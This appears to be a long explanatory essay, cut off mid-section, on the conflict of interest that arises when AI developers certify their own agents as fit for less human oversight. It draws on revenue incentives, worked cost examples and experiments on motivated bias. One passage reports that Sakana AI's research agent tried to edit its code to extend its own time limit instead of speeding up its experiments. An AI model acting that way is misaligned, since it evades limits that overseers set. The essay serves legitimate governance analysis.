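# Conflicts of interest when AI developers certify their own systems as trustworthy

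## Self-certification, conflict of interest and the argument about AI autonomy

Companies that build AI agents largely decide for themselves when those agents can work with less human checking. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Its autonomy is how much it may do without a person's approval. Self-certification is when a maker formally states that its own product meets a standard and no outsider decides the matter. Aviation, banking and the drug industry all let companies do part of the assessment of their own products or risks. AI developers sell the agents they assess, and critics object that an assessor with a financial stake in the result has a conflict of interest.

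*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Askell and colleagues expect that "autonomy will be extended as infrastructure and research let us trust Claude". If Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude and the end users disagree about safety, Anthropic makes the final decision through its own official processes, though Askell and colleagues acknowledge that government regulation can influence those processes. They also call commercial success central to Anthropic's mission, and they think a wiser civilisation would probably develop AI under less commercial pressure.

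### Agents, oversight and the documents developers publish

No definition of "agent" is generally accepted. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four characteristics that systems can have to different degrees: they pursue more complex goals, operate in more complex environments, plan and adapt independently, and act directly in the world. By these criteria, a program that carries out a computer intrusion is more of an agent than a chatbot that advises a human hacker.

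Oversight is people's ability to see, approve, stop or reverse what an agent does. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) list four components of effective oversight: the user needs adequate knowledge of what the system can do, a sufficient view of what it is doing, meaningful control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. As an example of what oversight has to catch, they cite an agent meant to automate scientific research, which the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When some of its experiments ran past their time limit during testing, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster.

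A pause button does little for a user who cannot tell what the agent has done. A developer can therefore reduce oversight without removing the button, by having the agent request approval less often or keep a less detailed record of its steps.

Developers explain their judgements in three kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does about them. A system card is the report on a particular model's tests and their results, released with the model. A risk report is the developer's written argument that the risk from its models is acceptable.

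The risk report resembles the safety case used in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The developer writes the case, someone reviews it, and a decision-maker acts on it. The reviewer may be an outside auditor or another of the developer's employees, and the decision-maker may be a regulator or the company's own board.

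Every such argument also needs to set the level of evidence or performance at which a system counts as safe enough. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least a thousand people reaches one in ten million per year. However strict such a threshold looks, if no outsider takes part, the same company chooses it, runs the tests and decides whether the results meet it.

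### What counts as a conflict of interest

The standard account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". A doctor's primary interest is the patient's welfare. The secondary interest is typically money, and there is usually nothing wrong with wanting it, since doctors have to earn a living. It becomes a problem when it carries more weight in a decision than it should. For an AI developer certifying its own agent, the primary interest is judging accurately whether the agent deserves trust, and the secondary interest is the revenue the developer earns if it decides that the agent does.

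The Institute of Medicine, the health advisory arm of the US National Academies, built on Thompson's work in a 2009 report. Its chapter on definitions, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, describes a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a *risk* of undue influence, so a conflict exists whether or not a financial interest sways anyone. Identifying a conflict therefore means judging the situation, not accusing anyone, though the chapter acknowledges that doctors and researchers sometimes take offence.

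People with a conflict of interest tend to reply that outsiders should judge their record or the decision itself, not their finances. The National Academies answer that outsiders can rarely establish motives, and that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. They add that most people affected by a decision cannot assess it, and those who can may not be able to until the damage is done. Both answers apply fairly well to AI agents. A customer cannot rerun a developer's internal tests, and may learn that an agent was too risky to use only after it has deleted something.

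It is less clear whether an account written for doctors applies to a company. Few people would say that a car dealer who praises a car has a conflict of interest, even though the dealer has an interest in the sale, because buyers expect the praise and discount it. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* locates the problem among people who must make expert judgements on behalf of others. Developers have put themselves in that group, at least in part. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants "to be publicly accountable for the decisions we're making", and a developer that publishes a safety framework invites others to rely on its judgement. Some of the people who bear the risk, such as the owner of a server that an agent damages, never bought anything and had no sales talk to discount.

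The term "conflict of interest" can also be applied too broadly. In work that Harvard's Ash Center describes, Thompson and the political scientist Archon Fung cite an economist barred from working on federal student-loan policy because she had student debt, as tens of millions of other Americans do. It therefore helps to grade conflicts by severity. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, a paper on how doctors write treatment advice, describes the Institute of Medicine's test, which is based on how likely a conflict is to distort judgement and how much harm would follow. The likelihood depends on the size of the secondary interest, the extent of the relationship and how much discretion the person making the judgement has. AI developers have a lot of discretion when they set their own pass marks.

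### Bias, fraud, incompetence and capture

Bias is a skew in judgement, and a judge with nothing to gain can still be biased. For example, a tester who reads only English transcripts will underrate an agent's failures in other languages. A conflict of interest makes bias more likely but does not guarantee it. Fraud requires knowledge and intent, as when a company reports that an agent passed a test that the company knows it failed. Incompetence requires neither a stake in the result nor dishonesty, since a team can write a test so easy that a broken agent passes. Regulatory capture happens to outside judges, so it cannot happen under self-certification, which has none. Inspectors who expect their next job to come from the companies they inspect, for example, may start to judge those companies leniently.

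The National Academies also distinguish conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two duties collide and neither clearly takes priority. For example, a doctor who keeps a contagious patient's secret may fail to protect someone else. AI developers face both kinds of conflict when they decide what to publish. Anthropic says it withholds some safety information because malicious actors could use it and because some of it is commercially sensitive. The duty to inform the public conflicts with the duty to protect it in the first case, and with the company's own income in the second. An outsider who sees only that information is missing cannot tell which reason led to the omission.

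### Who examines the product and who can refuse it

Self-certification is one of several ways to decide whether a product is fit for use.

| Arrangement | Who examines the product | Who can refuse approval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The maker's employees | The maker |
| Delegated certification | The maker's employees, on a regulator's behalf | The regulator, if it looks again at their findings |
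| Hired outside check | An outside organisation that the maker chooses and usually pays | The maker, unless a law or contract gives the outsider a veto |
| Regulator's own decision | The regulator's staff, often working from the maker's data | The regulator |

These kinds of certification can overlap in practice. Delegated certification, which US aviation authorities used for Boeing's 737 MAX, comes close to self-certification if the regulator has no time to recheck the company's work. A hired evaluator without a veto can improve the evidence while leaving the decision with the developer.

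Oversight of AI mostly falls between self-certification and review by a hired outsider. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. When developers give outsiders access to non-public information, they usually do so under one-off contracts, and they can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, adds that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, so they have seen little of how companies use and supervise their own agents internally.

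This began to change in the autumn of 2026. On October 15 Anthropic announced that people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, were beginning to receive much the same access as its own employees, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the arrangement fell short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Access lets outsiders check a developer's reasoning, but it does not necessarily give them any power over its decisions. Apollo Research, which does this kind of work, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it may achieve little if the findings carry little weight in decisions.

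### The argument in four premises

The case against developers as judges of their own agents runs as follows.

1. Less oversight raises the developer's revenue.
2. A certificate from a judge with an interest in the answer is weak evidence.
3. Developers now make this judgement themselves.
4. No other force fully corrects the conflict.

The conclusion is that developers cannot credibly judge when agents may act with less oversight.

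A certificate is credible here if the developer would probably not have issued it for an untrustworthy product. Suppose 100 agents reach the market, 90 of them trustworthy, and their developers certify them all. The developers are right 90 per cent of the time, but the certificates don't help a buyer tell which agents to trust, because the ten untrustworthy ones have them too. If a stricter certifier instead approved 85 of the trustworthy agents and one of the untrustworthy ones, a buyer who saw a certificate could raise their estimate of the probability that the agent is trustworthy from 90 per cent to almost 99.

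The conclusion is about how much a developer's word is worth as evidence, not how the agents behave, so it could hold even if nearly every agent were safe. It also doesn't establish that anyone else would judge better. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports a White House official saying that the companies have the most expertise. An outsider with no stake and little understanding could easily do worse.

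The premise about revenue is plausible. Passi and Singh observe that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action, and Tech Policy Press' *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* makes the same point about repeated approvals and constant monitoring. But these points are about usefulness, which doesn't necessarily translate into revenue. Sales figures would refute the premise if they showed that customers pay just as much for closely supervised agents. So would evidence that accidents with loosely supervised agents cost developers more than the extra autonomy earns them. Even then, some conflict of interest might remain, because the National Academies count professional advancement and recognition among secondary interests.

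A good set of comparisons would refute the claim that judges with a stake in the result give weak evidence if it showed that they passed bad products no more often than disinterested judges did. The claim also has less force when a test is so public and mechanical that anyone can repeat it, because a buyer can then rely on the test and ignore the judge.

Developers do not decide alone how much autonomy an AI agent has. Passi and Singh note that users can often configure it, and that the organisations deploying the agent set permissions, logging and policy. A hospital that buys an agent, for example, can insist on approving every action. But the developer still chooses which settings exist and which is the default, and it supplies much of the evidence the hospital relies on.

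An outside body with the power to refuse a system would properly refute the premise. In September, Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, relayed a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers regulate themselves. Such a body would count against the premise only if no developer could overrule it, and if developers funded it, the conflict of interest might move to the body itself. Curi reported the same month that the federal process was voluntary for now and that the White House favoured letting the industry find ways to police itself.

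The last premise is too easy to defend, because nothing fully corrects any conflict of interest. A fairer version is that no other force corrects the developer's conflict enough to make the certificate credible. That version would be false if reputation, outside evaluators, liability, insurance or law did so, alone or together. Evidence against it would be a pattern of developers withholding approval from profitable agents because one of these forces deterred them. A single case would prove little, since companies drop weak products for many reasons.

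Henry Papadatos, director of SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' openness was good but depended only on their goodwill. In July, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that a third-party review found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. That fits Papadatos's worry, although a company might also drop a protocol because it had done little good.

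## Why AI agents earn more when people check them less

The case against self-certification starts from the claim that developers earn more when people check their agents less. A business that uses an agent pays the developer for computing and pays its own staff to check the agent's work. If staff spend less time checking, each job costs the business less, and more jobs become worth giving to an agent. The developer can then sell more computing or charge more for it.

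### Where the savings come from

The most obvious saving is reviewers' wages. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose programmers each produced about 44 pull requests a month by April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the main program. The company was then spending $856 per programmer per month on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or roughly $19 per pull request. Paying an engineer to spend half an hour reviewing one would probably cost more.

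Agents also lose time waiting for people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent is cheaper than an idle employee because it uses almost no computing. But the customer still gets the work later, and a developer that charges for computing earns nothing while the agent waits.

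Attention also limits how many agents one person can supervise. One person can keep six agents busy if an hour of each agent's work takes ten minutes to check, or twelve if it takes five. Halving the checking time therefore lets the developer sell twice as much computing to the same customer. Claude Code's users already spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. They can't give it many more hours, so most further growth in use per person has to come from agents that run side by side or unattended.

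Some people cope by leaving more work unreviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI projects at 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though that gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. Among programmers who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30 per cent. That group had a rate of only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents explain at most part of the difference.

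Skipping approvals saves users more time as tasks get longer. A user can check a two-minute task with one look at the result, but a 300-step task needs 300 approvals if the user reviews each step.

How much a developer gains from lighter review depends partly on how it charges. A developer that charges by usage earns from every step an agent takes, including the wrong ones, and review reduces its sales mainly by slowing the agent down. A developer that charges by result covers the computing costs itself and earns nothing from failed attempts, so it has more reason to prevent errors that the customer can see. It still gains from lighter review, because it may not be paid until finished work has been reviewed. If it also supplies the reviewers, whatever it saves on them is profit. Neither way of charging makes the developer pay for harm to third parties.

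### A worked example

Suppose a task is worth $100 to a customer. Computing costs $5 and human review costs $40. An unreviewed agent has a 1 per cent chance of doing $10,000 of harm, and review halves that chance. The customer bears a tenth of any harm and other people bear the rest.

With review, the customer's expected share of the harm is $5 (a tenth of 0.5 per cent of $10,000), so the customer gains $100 − $5 − $40 − $5 = $50. Without review, that share doubles to $10, but the customer saves the $40 spent on review and gains $100 − $5 − $10 = $85, so a sensible customer drops the review.

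Keeping review is better when harm to everyone is counted. Dropping it raises the expected harm from $50 to $100, which turns the task's net gain of $5 into a net loss of $5. The customer ends up $35 better off, but everyone else ends up $45 worse off.

The customer's choice depends on how much of the harm it bears:

| Customer's share of harm | Customer's gain with review | Customer's gain without review | Customer's choice |
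|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $85 | No review |
| 50% | $30 | $45 | No review |
| 80% | $15 | $15 | Either |
| 100% | $5 | −$5 | Review |

More generally, review is worth its cost to the customer when *s* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* is greater than *c*, where *s* is the customer's share of the harm, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of harm without and with review, *H* is the size of the harm and *c* is the cost of review. In the example, review prevents $50 of expected harm and costs $40, so the customer chooses it only if it bears more than 80 per cent of the harm.

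These figures are invented, and the share in particular varies a lot between tasks. A company whose agent reorganises its own private files bears nearly all the damage if something goes wrong, so it has good reason to choose the right amount of review. If the agent sends emails or handles other people's money, much more of the harm can fall on outsiders. Courts could hold the customer or the developer liable for some of that harm, though there are limits on what either can be made to pay.

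### How much autonomy users choose

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could choose to have every action approved automatically. New users did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent among users who had completed about 750 sessions.

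Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each action and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but not every interruption is a safety check. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions), while 17 per cent of interruptions came from users who found it slow, stuck or excessive. The comparison also leaves out people who didn't trust the agent and gave up before they had much experience.

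People had some involvement in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex, among agents that customers built through Anthropic's public interface. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Its researchers used Claude to classify the actions. They could not see whether a customer's staff checked the results later, so the actual level of human review may be higher.

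The longest uninterrupted runs also grew. The top 0.1 per cent of turns in Claude Code lasted at least about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them, which it called a "deployment overhang". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar arguments. They may be right. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But all three companies sell AI, so they have a financial interest in concluding that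 customers supervise it too closely.

The study indirectly supports the premise about revenue. Once they knew the product, many users switched from the default setting to one that required less approval. Anthropic did not report whether those users paid more.

### More code but few more releases

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company studied by He and colleagues asked engineers to use AI to complete twice as many pull requests within a year. The study covered 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each programmer's output before and after adopting AI tools, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

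Pull requests per programmer rose 2.09-fold. In their main, more cautious estimate, the researchers found that a programmer's own use of AI raised output about 1.46-fold. The rest of the increase occurred among all programmers at once, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of it AI had caused. Programmers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so even the smaller figure is uncertain.

Reviewers could not keep up with pull requests, which tripled in number while the number of human reviewers grew by half. The share that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. AI developers can also sell automated reviewers, so a developer may gain twice when a customer replaces human checking.

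The company did not have to undo changes more often, which suggests that quality didn't suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects and doesn't show whether the code has become harder to maintain. They also had no comparable company that kept its old level of human review, so the study can't show how much output the company would have lost by doing the same.

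Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along the production process by studying more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. With the full range of AI tools, programmers saved 180 per cent more batches of code changes, worked on 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not.

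Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by how poorly AI output substitutes for the human work that follows it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what this implies. Let *X* be the code that AI produces, *H* the human effort that follows and *Y* the finished output:

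*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *X* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Even if the amount of code then grows without limit, *Y* rises only to about 1.26 unless people also put in more work.

This gives customers a strong reason to want less human work at the later stages, such as review. But people also manage releases, and an app has to find users, so cutting review alone might add little to what a customer can sell. A developer that charges by usage still earns money from the extra code, whether or not anyone releases it.

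### Who keeps the gain

In the worked example, dropping review saves the customer $35 per task after subtracting the extra harm the customer bears. If the developer has no competitors, it can charge up to $35 more per task for an agent that needs no review. With competition, the customer would keep more of the saving.

The developer can gain even if its price stays the same. Suppose another task is worth only $45 but has the same costs and risks. With review, the customer would lose $5, so it doesn't use the agent. Without review, the customer gains $30, and the developer sells $5 of computing it otherwise would not have sold. Counting the harm to everyone, the unreviewed task causes a net loss of $60. In practice a less valuable task may also be less dangerous, but skipping review does make it profitable to use agents on jobs worth too little to cover the cost of a reviewer.

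The company that He and colleagues studied increased its monthly spending on Claude Code from $42 to $856 per programmer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per programmer rose only about 1.7-fold, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Some of the increase probably came from a shift away from Cursor, another coding tool, which the company dropped in February 2026. The figures exclude Cursor's cost. Even so, the AI developer's revenue from this customer seems to have grown much faster than the customer's output, and He and colleagues did not measure what that output was worth.

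Many customers have been disappointed with AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40 per cent reported cost savings from AI below 10 per cent. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. A business that has the same people check the same things may therefore see little benefit, so both the business and the developer have a reason to change how the business supervises its agents.

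### What Anthropic tells investors

In the filing for its initial public offering, Anthropic described "Virtual Collaborators", AI systems that do complex, multi-step work alongside people (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). One of its products does such work autonomously, reading files and moving between applications. Anthropic also told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' costs per task by about 40 per cent compared with the previous model, which suggests that customers keep some of the gain when models improve.

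Rijo also reports that office users who don't write code spend under $75 a month on average, far less than the $856 per programmer at the company that He and colleagues studied. The two groups differ in many ways, and coding uses a lot of computing even under close supervision. But the comparison shows how much more an AI developer might earn if office workers handed long tasks to agents as programmers do.

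Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI systems improve AI systems, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. That would give the company a reason to want less human checking of its own agents as well as its customers' agents. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that customers can leave at any time, but Anthropic would still owe the money. Anthropic therefore needs people to use its models heavily.

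The law does not require Anthropic to put profit first. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. That duty may change how the company responds to the incentive, but it doesn't remove it. Anthropic's statements to investors tie its growth to autonomous work in general, so they are weaker evidence that removing human review would raise its revenue.

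### Objections to the premise

Buyers pay to avoid harm that they would suffer themselves, so careless developers should lose customers to careful ones over such harm. This gives developers good reason to fix the failures that customers notice, but they still benefit when customers check less. In the worked example, halving the risk is worth only $5 to the customer, because other people bear most of the harm. A developer could charge up to $5 more for an agent that was twice as safe when unreviewed, while the customer would save $40 by not reviewing it. Reliability and autonomy also sell well together, since a customer who trusts an agent has less reason to pay someone to watch it.

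A public failure can also cost a developer sales. Suppose the developer keeps $10 of the $35 that the customer saves on each task by dropping review, and that dropping review causes one more harmful incident in every 200 tasks. Those 200 tasks bring the developer an extra $2,000, so it profits unless each additional incident costs it more than $2,000 on average. If outsiders trace only one in ten of these incidents to the developer's agent, each traced incident has to cost the developer more than $20,000 to outweigh the gain.

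A loss of that size is quite possible. Rijo reports that 11,900 of Anthropic's customers spend more than $100,000, and losing one would cancel the extra income from 10,000 such tasks. Unlimited autonomy is therefore unlikely to be the most profitable choice, and a developer that expects customers to find out about failures has a strong reason to keep some checks. That reason is much weaker when damage appears slowly or nobody connects it to the agent.

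Another objection is that some human review catches so little that dropping it hardly matters. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully, but people can approve code without examining much of it.

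If review in the worked example cut the chance of harm only from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, it would prevent $10 of expected harm at a cost of $40, so dropping it would be right even after counting harm to everyone. But the unreviewed task would lose $5 overall, so it would be best not to give it to that agent at all. If a safer agent had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm without review and a 0.05 per cent chance with it, the task would be worth $85 without review and $50 with it, counting all harm. The developer would then earn more by checking less, and society would also be better off.

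It is hard to know which case applies. If review costs $40 and always halves the risk, it is worth paying for when the unreviewed agent causes harm more than 0.8 per cent of the time. The difference between a 0.7 per cent rate and a 1 per cent rate therefore determines whether an agent needs review. Even after 10,000 realistic trial tasks, an estimate of 1 per cent would have a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points either way. Developers often have to decide on less evidence than that, and they earn more if they decide the agent is safe enough.

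## How an interest in the outcome weakens a judgement

A developer that earns more when its agent is lightly supervised can misjudge the agent in good faith, because people find it easier to believe what suits them. It can also judge the agent correctly and tell outsiders something more favourable. Outsiders are misled either way, but the remedies differ. The threat of a fine may stop an employee from lying about a test result, but it does little to correct one who wrongly believes the agent is safe.

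### What a certificate is worth

Suppose outsiders think a system is 80 per cent likely to be trustworthy before they hear from its developer. The developer certifies 95 per cent of trustworthy systems and 20 per cent of untrustworthy ones. Out of 100 such systems, 76 of the 80 trustworthy ones get a certificate, and so do 4 of the 20 untrustworthy ones. That makes 76 of the 80 certified systems trustworthy, so a certificate raises the outsiders' estimate from 80 to 95 per cent.

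If the developer's interest leads it to certify 70 per cent of untrustworthy systems, 14 of them get a certificate instead of 4, and only 76 of the 90 certified systems are trustworthy. A certificate then raises the estimated chance that a system is trustworthy to about 84 per cent, a gain of 4 points instead of 15.

In general, the chance that a certified system is trustworthy is

*p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

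where *p* is the outsiders' estimate beforehand, and *a* and *b* are the shares of trustworthy and untrustworthy systems that the developer certifies. With *p* at 80 per cent and *a* at 95 per cent, the results for different values of *b* are:

| Untrustworthy systems certified | Chance that a certified system is trustworthy | Chance that a refused system is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 20% |
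| 28% | 93% | 22% |
| 50% | 88% | 29% |
| 70% | 84% | 40% |
| 95% | 80% | 80% |

Outsiders who know how lenient the developer is aren't deceived, but they learn little from its certificates. Outsiders who mistake a lenient developer for a careful one are worse off, because they expect 5 per cent of certified systems to be untrustworthy when the real figure is 16 per cent.

### How far people believe what suits them

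The jump from 20 to 70 per cent is invented. Experiments give some idea of how much sincere bias really distorts judgement.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which pairs of people negotiated over a lawsuit. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000, and both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony. Before negotiating, each person guessed how much a real judge had awarded and was rewarded for accuracy. If the pair failed to settle within 30 minutes, the judge's award of $30,560 applied and both sides paid legal fees. Even so, people playing the motorcyclist guessed an award almost twice as high, on average, as people playing the driver. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were also much more likely to fail to settle.

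*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a bargaining experiment in which some people learned their role before reading the case and others only after making their guesses about the case. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. This suggests that people slant evidence as they take it in, which is a problem for a developer's own testers, who know which side they are on before testing begins.

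The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found that knowing the roles early again reduced settlements, but by much less. They considered the replication a success, although their statistical analysis supported no effect more than an effect.

*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a large bias among 391 law students who took part in a mock Supreme Court argument. Over half of those randomly assigned to argue for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under 20 per cent of those who argued against it. In most of the classes, students had known their side for 40 minutes or less. Reminding some students in writing that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

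An interest in the outcome can also bias professionals. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors five cases in which accounting standards offered no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the others. When the auditors had to work out the correct figures themselves, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

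An 8-point rise would weaken a certificate only slightly in the worked example. If the developer certified 28 per cent of untrustworthy systems instead of 20, a certificate would still raise the outsiders' estimate to 93 per cent. The law students' results suggest a larger effect, but they compare two opposing sides, and the gap between an advocate and a neutral judge would be smaller. The auditors may also have been unusually careful, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a criminal conviction, and their consent form mentioned bias. They were also only imagining a client, whereas a developer's staff work for a real company.

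Moore and colleagues also tested whether people could set a bias aside when they were paid to be accurate. A buyer and a seller, each with an adviser, negotiated over a fictional company. The advisers also valued the company in private and earned a bonus if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers valued it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by only about $0.1 million.

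Some advisers received a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains and some the chance of future business. These differences had no detectable effect on their private valuations. With fewer than 20 advisers on each pay scheme, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even the advisers on a fixed fee were biased, so a developer can't assume that taking away its safety staff's bonuses or shares will make them neutral.

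In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) reduced the bias in the lawsuit experiments by asking half of their 49 pairs of business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Only 4 per cent of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of the others, and the average gap between the two sides' guesses was about $4,700, compared with $21,800. Telling people about the bias had not worked in earlier experiments. They expected it in their opponents but thought they were immune themselves. A developer could try something similar by having its testers write the best case that an agent is unsafe before they decide whether it passes.

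That exercise may not help if the pass mark is too low. Research described by Carnegie Mellon University found that doctors and financial planners showed motivated bias when they judged conflict-of-interest rules for their own fields. AI developers are in a similar position when they write the safety frameworks that apply to them.

### Moral seduction

Bias can also grow over time. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use "moral seduction" to mean a gradual build-up of pressure that leads professionals to slant their conclusions, mostly without noticing. They give the example of an auditor who accepts a practice that is barely within the rules. The next year the client goes slightly beyond the rules, and the auditor lets it pass because objecting would call the earlier decision into question. In the third year the auditor approves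 a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it. By the fourth year the auditor and client are both covering up the violation, though neither set out to commit fraud.

An interest in the outcome can weaken a judgement partly because the drawbacks of honesty are immediate. An auditor who objects disappoints people they work with every day and may lose the client, while the scandal that could follow from staying silent might never come.

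An AI developer's standards could slip gradually, as an auditor's can. Suppose a model narrowly fails a test and the staff decide, with some justification, that the test was too strict. When the next model fails by a little more, they compare it with the model they have already released instead of with the original pass mark. Each decision looks reasonable, but after several releases the company is certifying models it would once have rejected. Because AI developers release models more often than companies publish annual accounts, this could happen faster than in auditing.

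Moore and colleagues present this step-by-step account as a hypothesis and acknowledge that studies have produced conflicting results on whether consulting fees biased auditors. They also suggest that people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. If so, a reviewer who only signs off a product team's safety case might approve a biased case that they would not have written. But in the later experiment with 139 auditors, those who first worked out their own answer were about as likely to approve the company's accounts as those who saw the company's version first.

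If most bias is unconscious, a search for incriminating messages will usually fail to find it. US financial regulators looked for a "smoking gun" at hearings on auditors' independence in 2000, and accounting lobbyists replied that nobody had shown that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Similarly, an AI developer's internal emails might show that its staff all sincerely believed an agent was safe, but the staff could still be wrong.

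### Whether disclosure helps

Many professions require people to disclose their conflicts of interest so that others can discount their advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, describes an experiment with 147 students that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in 2005. Some students estimated the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it for about ten seconds from a metre away. Others examined the jar closely and advised them. The estimators earned more if their estimates were accurate. Some advisers also earned more if the estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was too high.

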